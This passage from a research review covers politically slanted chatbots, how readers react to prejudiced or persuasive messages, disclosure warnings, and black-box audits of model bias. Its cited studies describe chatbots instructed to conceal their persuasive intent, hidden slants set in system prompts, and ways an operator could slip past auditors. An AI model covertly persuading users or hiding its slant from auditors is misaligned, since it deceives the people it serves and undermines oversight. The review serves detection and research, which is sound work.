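The human rights argument meant holding American citizens responsible for a foreign government, yet it softened liberals' judgement of the speaker in all five cases and conservatives' in two. A right-wing reason, that the group threatened traditional American values, mostly had no effect on liberals or conservatives. Liberals apparently judged the speaker less harshly partly because the human rights argument made the speaker seem politically closer to them and less bigoted in general.

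In the last experiment, which concerned only prejudice against Jews, participants on average rated the prejudiced person about half a point higher if the person cited Israel's war in Gaza or claimed that Jews had too much power. They rated the person about half a point lower for calling Jews genetically inferior. The effect of each reason did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives. Biological racism of the kind that Nazis promoted still offends people, but a conspiracy theory may not provoke the same reaction.

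People who are liberal on race and see no acceptable reason for an openly racist message are therefore the most likely to punish it. Racially resentful people who feel threatened are the most likely to accept it, particularly when politicians they trust don't object. A general-purpose chatbot serves both groups, and a single offended user can publish a screenshot, so its operator can't rely on the tolerance of other users.

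### Other countries and left-wing hostility

Western Europe also has norms against prejudice, and a speaker's history seems to matter there. Newman and colleagues cite work by Blinder, Ford and Ivarsflaten (2013) on voters who view immigrants negatively but do not want to be prejudiced. These voters tend to avoid radical right parties with fascist roots and are more willing to support similar parties without them. Even a carefully worded message can therefore fail because of who sends it. For the same reason, an operator with a neutral reputation might have an advantage over a known extremist group, though nobody has tested this with chatbots.

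Norms vary between countries. Christiani mentions Jair Bolsonaro, who won Brazil's presidency in 2018 after calling Black activists "animals", and the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, who called refugees "Muslim invaders". These cases show that open hostility doesn't always prevent electoral success, but they don't show whether it helped. We can't learn that from the American experiments, because most of them concern white people's attitudes towards Black or Latino Americans and depend on the history between those groups.

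These studies provide even less evidence about extremism on the left. Moon and colleagues come closest, but their speakers expressed a personal dislike and made no political appeal. An openly extremist left-wing chatbot might praise revolutionary violence or express contempt for landlords or white rural Christians. No experiment described here tests whether readers would punish such messages, or whether a coded version would escape notice. Researchers could apply Moon and colleagues' method directly, varying the target of the hostility and the reason for it while keeping its strength the same for left and right.

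## Whether users notice a slanted chatbot, and whether noticing protects them

In the main experiment on politically slanted chatbots, about half the users said afterwards that the chatbot was biased, but they seem to have moved towards its views about as far as the users who did not notice. Warnings before a conversation protect users better, particularly if they identify the side the chatbot favours or its purpose. None of the chatbots in these experiments expressed open hatred, so the results concern slants within ordinary politics.

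### How far a slanted chatbot moves people

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans online for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Each participant used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Hidden instructions produced the slant and kept party labels out of the answers. Participants knew they were talking to an AI model but not that it might be biased.

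In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, or the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. Most treated the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% of first messages simply asked what the subject was. The researchers then measured how far each person's opinion had moved in the conservative direction, Y, and estimated for each party

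log[P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = aₖ + β₁L + β₂C

Here k is any point on the scale of possible changes. L is 1 for people who used the liberal chatbot, C is 1 for people who used the conservative one, and both are 0 for people who used the neutral one.

On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger conservative shift by roughly four for both Democrats (β₂ = 1.44) and Republicans (β₂ = 1.42). The liberal chatbot had no clear effect on these subjects, apparently because even the neutral chatbot moved both parties leftward, leaving little room for more. On subjects that conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot moved both parties to the left. The conservative chatbot moved Democrats to the right but not Republicans, who mostly agreed with it already. The differences between the two slants' effects may therefore reflect how much room people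 had to move.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot was slanted against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
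|---|---|---|
| **Education** | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| **Welfare** | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| **Public safety** | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| **Veterans** | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The only significant shifts relative to the neutral chatbot were on education in both groups, on veterans among Democrats, and on public safety among Republicans.

The three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques in this task, but the conservative one emphasised safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents. A user who checked such answers for false statements might find none.

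*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested emphasis more directly. Its chatbots gave 336 Americans the same facts about defence spending but framed them either neutrally or through values that favoured a cut or an increase. The framing alone moved people's preferences in the intended direction on average. However, a third of the conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of the liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase. Some held their original position more strongly afterwards.

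This resistance is consistent with Fisher and colleagues' result, because opinions can shift towards a chatbot's position on average even if a minority move away from it. People may also find it easier to resist on defence spending than on the Lacey Act, because they already have opinions about defence spending. But Wise and colleagues excluded 178 of their 514 recruits for connection problems or not finishing, so the shares who resisted are uncertain.

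### Who noticed the slant

At the end of their experiment, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the models had been biased in any way. Of those who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and the share was the same in both parties. Some people would presumably say this about any chatbot, and the researchers did not ask which side the model favoured, so the share who recognised the actual slant may be lower.

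Recognising bias did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence in either task. This is weak evidence that noticing offers no protection, because only 101 people with a slanted chatbot called it biased, or about 25 for each combination of party and slant. A moderate protective effect would have been very hard to detect with so few people, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the lack of statistical power.

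The researchers also could not randomly assign people to notice the bias. A chatbot that happened to argue more forcefully in one conversation may have been both easier to recognise as biased and more persuasive, which would hide any protection that noticing gave. The experiment shows that people can recognise a bias and still be influenced by it, but it does not show that recognising the bias gives no protection.

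Knowing more about AI may protect users a little. Democrats who said they knew more than most people about AI changed their views less on the conservative subjects, but the other results were at best marginal. Fisher and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI, although their evidence is only a correlation with self-rated knowledge.

### Slanted summaries and writing assistants

Many people read AI-written text without having a conversation with a chatbot. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no summary. Summaries emphasising benefits moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations in their direction, and those emphasising harms moved them by 0.27. Only the summaries emphasising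 harms clearly affected support for policies.

Xu and colleagues found that a summary affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though this was clear only for harms. People who trusted AI more were more influenced on four of the six measures. The study was about health, but an operator that controls a search page could use selective summaries and prominent placement in party politics too.

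A reader who spots one slanted summary can't tell whether the operator intended the slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that browsers occasionally add a slant to neutral articles, usually that of the outlet that published them. Browsers gave right-leaning summaries of 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets and left-leaning summaries of 6% of those from left-leaning outlets. Shifts in the opposite direction were rare.

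Writing assistants can influence the user's own words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion. Other experiments on automatic suggestions found no such influence, and Fisher and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

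An assistant's effects may also reach people who never use it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without help from a leading AI model, and 11,091 others judged the writers without knowing who had used AI. The researchers concluded that the help distorted how readers saw the writers' opinions. They studied ordinary assistants, so an operator that added a deliberate slant could make the distortion larger or push it in a chosen direction.

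### What concealment costs the operator

An operator can tell a chatbot to hide its aim, but the chatbot may then persuade fewer people. The best evidence comes from a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

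| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **High in the search results** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| **First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot tries to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot tries to persuade and hides its intent** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

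Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot only tried to persuade, 22.3% of participants noticed bias, compared with 14.6% when it also hid its intent.

Hiding the intent thus nearly halved detection but also reduced persuasion by 20.5 percentage points. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the ordinary persuader raised persuasion by 34.4 points and detection by 14.3, while the concealed persuader raised them by only 13.8 and 5.9. Concealment shrank both increases by about 60%, so the operator got no more persuasion for each point of detection. The models apparently became harder to notice mainly because they persuaded less.

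The models' responses support this explanation. Salvi and colleagues found that three tactics were most closely associated with the choice of a sponsored book: adding caveats about the other books, describing those books flatly, and tailoring the recommendation to the reader. The concealed models used all three less. The ordinary persuaders described unsponsored books flatly 42 points more often than sponsored ones, while the concealed models' gap was only 8 points. Describing every book with equal enthusiasm makes a chatbot harder to suspect, but it removes an effective way to steer the choice.

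Differences in tactics and wording statistically accounted for over 90% of the lost persuasion. But the models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the missing tactics caused the loss. Salvi and colleagues also ran the ordinary version in January 2026 and the concealed one in February, so they didn't randomly assign participants between the two. Still, a three-week gap is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference.

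### Why shopping may not transfer to politics

It is easy to influence which book someone chooses, because most people have no settled opinion about a novel they haven't read and a poor choice matters little. Many voters have settled opinions on immigration or taxes and know some of the arguments for their own side, so they may notice when a chatbot leaves those arguments out. A shopper can't tell that a flat description undersells an unfamiliar book, and a voter is in much the same position on an obscure subject like the Lacey Act.

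A bookseller needs the customer to pick a particular product today, while a political operator might be content with a small shift among millions of people over several months. Such an operator could accept weaker persuasion in return for less risk. But repeated conversations would give users more chances to notice a pattern, and Salvi and colleagues tested only one session.

No experiment appears to have measured the same trade-off in politics. Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots all avoided party labels, so they could not be compared with an openly partisan version. Graham and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that a political operator might give up less by hiding a slant, because giving a model ChatGPT's usual tone removed most of its extreme remarks but left well over half of its average slant. But they measured only what the model wrote, and a milder answer might also persuade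 fewer readers.

### Telling people that text comes from AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. This requirement does not cover the system's politics.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human expert, or left it unlabelled. The messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

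In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the image's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An image can serve as evidence that something happened, and a label undermines that evidence. Labels have less effect on political text, perhaps because an argument about drug imports is the same whoever wrote it.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

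In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and was told not to reveal its goal. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw the same notice with an explanation that the chatbot's task was to change their opinion. The explanation also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the main part of its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

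Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 points with the AI notice, but by only 6.3 points when people saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The AI notice probably failed because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. The purpose and instructions were new to them, and people who saw these were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more.

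Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation to every group as outreach from a campaign that promoted the policy. Participants therefore had reason to expect advocacy even without the full disclosure, but learning the chatbot's purpose still halved its effect. Users of a supposedly neutral assistant have less reason to expect advocacy, so the same disclosure might protect them more. This is an inference, because the study did not test a chatbot that claimed to be neutral.

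It is also unclear whether people reacted to the disclosed purpose, the named position or the order to conceal it. A covert operator has no reason to publish any of these honestly, so disclosure would depend on a legal duty and someone able to check it. In July 2025, the published part of Grok's prompt left out the lines that xAI later blamed for the antisemitic posts.

### Telling people that the chatbot is against their party

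In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. The model was instructed to be truthful and tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold.

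Before the conversation, some participants read that training data might bias ChatGPT against their party's views. Others read a stronger version, which added facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. A third group read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a side. The rest read nothing.

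Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning, and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The milder warning therefore reduced the persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The general warning was significantly less effective than either. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% did so after the stronger one.

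The warnings reduced persuasion in both parties, with no significant difference between them. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more instead of ignoring the chatbot, much like the participants who saw the chatbot's instructions in the British experiment.

This resistance kept some people from accepting a correction that most economists would support. A warning of partisan bias can therefore lead people to resist good information as well as bad, whether or not the answer is slanted. A politician who calls every chatbot biased might reduce an honest chatbot's influence as much as a covertly slanted one's.

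General warnings may work better when people are checking an AI system's decisions than when they are debating with it. In an experiment set in medicine, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that people followed fewer wrong recommendations when told how often the AI was wrong than when told how often it was right. Both statements contained the same information, so the effect came from the emphasis on error.

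### Why these results differ

People can notice a chatbot's bias themselves, read that it is hostile to their party, or see its instructions. Each of these gives them different information at a different time. The table compares all three with the AI notice and the shopping labels.

| What people learned | How they learned it | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot was biased** | They noticed it themselves | No significant reduction |
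| **The chatbot was an AI** | A notice before and during the conversation | No meaningful change |
| **The chatbot was biased against their party** | A warning before the conversation | Reduction of 23% or 28% |
| **The chatbot aimed to persuade them, and how** | A card before the conversation and a banner during it | Reduction of about half |
| **The chatbot was promoting certain books** | A warning beforehand and labels on the books | No significant reduction |

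Sample size alone could explain much of why warnings about a bias appeared to protect people more than noticing it did. DiGiuseppe and Robison had more than 500 people in each group and still could not tell whether their stronger warning removed 16% or 40% of the persuasion. Fisher and colleagues had about 25 people who noticed the bias in each combination, so they would probably have missed a protective effect as large as that warning's.

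Timing probably matters as well. A warning lets people look for weak arguments from the first message, whereas someone who gradually becomes suspicious may already have accepted several claims. People who are warned also know what to guard against, while someone who only senses a bias may not know which facts the chatbot left out, and so can't correct for them.

It is harder to explain why more than half of the participants in the shopping study still chose a sponsored book, since the labels appeared early and identified the exact books. Shoppers may regard promotion as normal and see no harm in a sponsored book that sounds good. The labels also disclosed nothing dishonest, while the British participants learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose. Evidence of concealment may make people resist, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

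### Comparison with implicit and explicit appeals

In Mendelberg's theory, voters reject a racial appeal once they recognise that it breaks the norm of equality. The chatbot experiments test only part of this theory.

The British experiment tests unawareness most clearly because the chatbot had the same instructions in every group and only participants' knowledge of its purpose varied. Knowing the purpose halved the effect, so the chatbot's influence depended partly on people not knowing it. The theory of racial appeals predicts that an appeal will fail more completely than this once people understand the message. The effect may have persisted because the chatbot also gave people facts and arguments, which could still seem convincing after they knew its aim.

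DiGiuseppe and Robison tested distrust of the source, which is a different mechanism from a reaction to a violated norm. A Democrat may discount a chatbot that seems to favour Republicans without thinking it has said anything shameful. Human critics face a similar problem, since calling an attack racial did not help every candidate in Tokeshi and Mendelberg's experiments.

No chatbot experiment here tests the norm of equality, because none of the chatbots insulted a group or used coded language about one. The closest result concerns a norm against hidden persuasion. British participants who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, but they were hardly angry. They might react very differently to praise for Hitler or for revolutionary violence. The experiments also measured average shifts in opinion rather than racial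 priming, so a chatbot could have given prejudice more weight in participants' opinions without the experiments detecting it.

Critics usually expose a racial appeal after voters have seen it, but most of these warnings came beforehand. There is little evidence on warnings that come afterward. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to signals from participants' bodies, and the researchers revealed this halfway through. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the effect on their attitudes was less clear. The researchers always revealed it at the same point, so the passage of time could explain either change.

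Salvi and colleagues also told participants at the end which books had been promoted. Before this, roughly a third had chosen to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the disclosure, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, so most people who had kept a book still wanted it. If political opinions behave the same way, exposing a slanted chatbot after people have used it would hurt its operator's reputation but reverse only a small part of its influence.

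## Detecting slant from a model's answers

A user sees one conversation and has little to compare it with. An outside auditor can ask a chatbot the same questions hundreds of times and compare the answers with earlier ones or with those of other chatbots. This is a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers, not its instructions or weights.

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by comparing its answers with a record of earlier ones, which requires no view on politics. This comparison can miss even a heavy slant if the operator added it before launch, because the model may never change afterward. To judge whether the model leans to one side, the auditor needs a standard of neutrality but no earlier record.

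### A statistical test for changes

In September 2025, Kröger and Barkett adapted a test that Levin and colleagues had designed to detect whether someone else was using a company's secret system prompt. An auditor would apply the adapted test to a chatbot as follows.

1. Write a few open questions on a political subject. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment, on matters such as economic inequality and what schools should emphasise.
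2. Put each question to the chatbot several times and store the answers. Do the same again at a later date.
3. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Average the embeddings from each date and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
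5. For each question, mix the old and new answers and deal them at random into two batches of the original size. Calculate the similarity again, and repeat this many times.
6. Count how often the shuffled batches were at least as different from each other as the real ones.

The last step gives the p-value:

p = (number of shuffles with s* ≤ s) / (total number of shuffles)

Here s is the similarity between the real batches and s* is the similarity after a shuffle. If the chatbot has not changed, an answer's date makes no difference, so the real batches should be about as similar as any shuffled pair. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, p is 0.003. Kröger and Barkett treated any p below 0.05 as a change.

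The test was tried on pairs of system prompts. In most pairs, one prompt was neutral and the other biased. In the rest, both prompts were identical, so any alarm was false.

| Bias added to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A religious worldview** | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| **A religious worldview** | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| **A religious worldview** | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
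| **Belief in a conspiracy theory or scandal, not to be mentioned** | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| **Belief in a conspiracy theory or scandal, not to be mentioned** | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| **Belief in a conspiracy theory or scandal, not to be mentioned** | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| **Conservative Christian values in Grok 4's published prompt** | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

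The conspiracy experiment comes closest to covert slant. Its prompts told the model to let a belief influence its answers without stating it, and its questions were about general politics, not the belief. The test still detected nearly every change.

Some of Kröger and Barkett's detections may reflect the extra text in the biased prompts and not the belief. The neutral prompts were a single line long, and the biased ones added a sentence or two. Levin and colleagues had found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference, but Kröger and Barkett did not try adding a harmless sentence of the same length.

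The perfect score for Grok 4 also shows less than it appears to, because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one biased version of the prompt, and all 37 detections were of that same change. Their "neutral" version was xAI's published prompt, which already contained the "politically incorrect" instruction. The test measures change from that starting prompt, so it counts any slant already in it as neutral.

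### What an alarm can mean

An auditor therefore needs answers from before the slant began. Public archives can sometimes supply them. For example, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) released a dataset of models' answers from that election season. But an archive helps only if it covers the same chatbot and the auditor can repeat the questions under the same conditions.

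An alarm also doesn't show in which political direction the answers shifted, if any. The test would probably have flagged OpenAI's January 2026 rewrite of a system prompt to make a model more conversational, though the change had no evident political purpose. Kröger and Barkett suggest then comparing the answers with the positions of political parties, but they doubt that existing methods for this are cheap enough to run often or sensitive enough to detect a shift in emphasis. They also tested only system prompts, and a slant from fine-tuning or restricted search sources might be harder to detect.

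Repeated use brings false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, an unchanged chatbot will set off about one test in 20. An auditor who checks 20 topics every month runs 240 tests a year and should expect

20 × 12 × 0.05 = 12

false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in any given month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The auditor could lower the threshold to 0.05/240, about 0.0002, which would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below about 5%. The test would then miss smaller changes, and the auditor would need at least 5,000 shuffles per test, because with 1,000 the lowest p-value above zero is 0.001. The auditor could instead store two batches of early answers and confirm each alarm by comparing the second batch with a new set of answers. If an alarm counts only when both checks fail, the expected number of false alarms falls to 240 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.6 a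 year. Kröger and Barkett mention repeated testing but simulate only a single comparison over time.

### Paired requests from opposite sides

To find the direction of a slant, an auditor can write two requests that differ only in their politics. One might ask for help arguing that the government should spend more on rent support, and the other for help arguing that it should spend less. The auditor can then compare the answers. The chatbot may have given four pieces of evidence for one side and two for the other, added objections to only one of the essays, or refused only one of the requests.

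If Lᵢ and Rᵢ are the scores for the left-wing and right-wing answers in pair i, the average of Rᵢ − Lᵢ over all pairs measures the overall lean. Shifts in opposite directions, like Grok's in July 2025 on the economy and on some social issues, partly cancel out in this average, so an auditor should also report the size of the gap within each pair, or at least the results by topic.

Refusals complicate the scoring. A chatbot that refuses both requests treats the two sides equally but helps neither, and partial refusals are even harder to score. Anthropic scores pairs of answers automatically with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checked this method by having OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded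 helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A covert operator could exploit this by having a model respond politely to one side's requests without fulfilling them.

OpenAI varies the political tone of its questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The evaluation has about 500 prompts on about 100 topics, and approaches each topic from five political perspectives, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* reports. A model then scores the answers for five faults:

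- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's charged language
- expressing political opinions of its own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

A Civic Tech Field Guide page quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its models stayed "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 had 30% less bias than earlier models. The charged prompts matter because people who argue about politics rarely phrase their questions like a survey. But the 30% reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how biased the earlier models were, and the bias score averages five faults, so it mixes political slant with rudeness.

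OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their own products, used models to grade the answers, and have since replaced the models they tested. Anthropic says it tests for bias before every launch. A more basic limit is that a developer's evaluation covers the model as the developer supplies it, and an operator can write a slanted system prompt afterward.

### Ratings by partisans

An auditor can also ask readers to judge slant. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 assessments in total. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*.

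*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. This agreement makes the evidence useful, because a slant seen only by Republicans might have reflected their own politics. Readers perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived left-wing slant, despite the company's promises of unbiased answers. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

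Harrison describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that, when asked about the death penalty, recommended abolition because the penalty leaves no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning, so people can recognise at least some one-sided selections of arguments.

When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told the models to be neutral, readers judged the answers less slanted and of higher quality. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers expressed more uncertainty and contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful".

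Part of this improvement may come from how the answers sounded. Debevc and colleagues found that a centrist role made a model's questionnaire answers much milder but left most of them leaning the same way. A cautiously worded answer can still omit the best evidence for one side, and readers who don't know that evidence won't notice the omission. Ratings are therefore a good measure of the slant people perceive, but that is not the slant a covert operator has most reason to hide. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall warn that perceived slant should be only one of several criteria, because readers can also perceive slant in accurate information.

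Such surveys cost too much to repeat regularly. Hall hopes models can eventually predict how people would rate an answer, but said in 2025 that they could not yet do this accurately.

### Two pictures of Grok

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* asked several models questions from the same study and requested answers of at most 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

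The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. Its answers supported taxing the wealthy more and abolishing the electoral college. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 43%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

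OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. A 30-word limit leaves little space for two sides, so it probably made every model look more slanted. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini's answers included both sides.

In another test four months later, Grok looked solidly Republican. On 21 October 2026 the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American congressional and governors' races. Each question named only the race, and the models had to search the web, choose one candidate and avoid hedging. Convovo repeated each question three times. Lin (林, 2026) gives the method and the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI Have Party Leanings Too?").

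| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **The Democrat** | 1,082 | 86 |
| **The Republican** | 29 | 952 |
| **Another candidate** | 13 | 24 |
| **Refusal** | 313 | 375 |
| **Total** | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When GPT chose a major-party candidate, it picked the Democrat 97% of the time; when Grok did, it picked the Republican 92% of the time. These widely quoted figures leave out refusals, and as shares of all answers they fall to 75% and 66%. The gap between the models is large either way, and the quality of the candidates is unlikely to explain it because both models were asked about the same races.

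### Why the tests disagree

The two tests agree about OpenAI's models, which leaned left in both. They disagree about Grok, and several differences between them could be responsible.

The *Post* counted arguments about policies, while Convovo counted choices between candidates. A model could give left-leaning reasons for taxing the wealthy and still recommend a Republican because of something it read about the opponent. In a forced choice, a model that finds the Republican slightly better in every race will choose the Republican every time, so 92% measures how consistent Grok's preference was, not how strong.

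Web search may have mattered a great deal. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed two things at once, so either the missing search results or the party labels could have caused the refusals. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the slant in the experiment to the models' choice of sources and topics, which fits the search explanation better.

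The tests also used different models. Grok went from version 4.3 to 4.7 between the tests, and its developer may have changed its training or instructions.

A third method gives a result compatible with both. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale, and found that they generally hadn't changed in response to the new politics in Washington, with Grok the one notable exception. A chatbot can move a long way to the right and still give more left-leaning than right-leaning arguments if it began far enough to the left. "Grok has moved right" and "Grok leans left" can therefore both be true, and quoting only one can mislead.

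### The developer interface and the app

Both tests used an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's question. An app adds the company's own system prompt and may also add filters and a memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI responded that API tests do not represent people's experience of ChatGPT.

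Operators build their own chatbots on the API, so a news site that connected GPT-6.1 Sol to its election page might get Convovo's results rather than the app's refusals. API tests are therefore a much better guide to what an operator starts with than to what a particular operator's users see.

Tests of a model's answers can also miss a slant. The *Post* sent every model the same short system prompt about length and style. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative and Christian, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Gab may have failed to make Arya conservative, or Arya's politics may depend on instructions that were missing from the *Post*'s requests. Grok's politics apparently depended on such instructions in the *New York Times* test of 2025.

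An API request may contain text that the auditor did not add. Convovo added no system prompt, but every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra input tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), or roughly 900 words of English. Convovo could neither read nor remove them. They may be directions for using the search tool, safety rules, political guidance or a mixture, and nobody outside the company knows which. This evidence does not show that they are a secret Republican instruction. But because Convovo tested Grok together with this text, its results cannot separate the effect of training from that of instructions.

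### Testing in users' own accounts

Auditors can find out what an app's users see by recruiting some of them. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterm elections. Each user asked the same questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

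The repetition matters because answers vary at random. The researchers measured the difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the difference between two answers without memory. This left a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The change seemed to come from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting.

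These results are preliminary and the effect is small. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended it, so it is not a covert slant in the sense used here. It still matters for detection, because an auditor with an empty account would have missed it, and one who averaged over all users might have found that the shifts towards each party cancelled out. An operator that deliberately showed different slants to different people could pass most of the tests in this section.

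### The leanings of model judges

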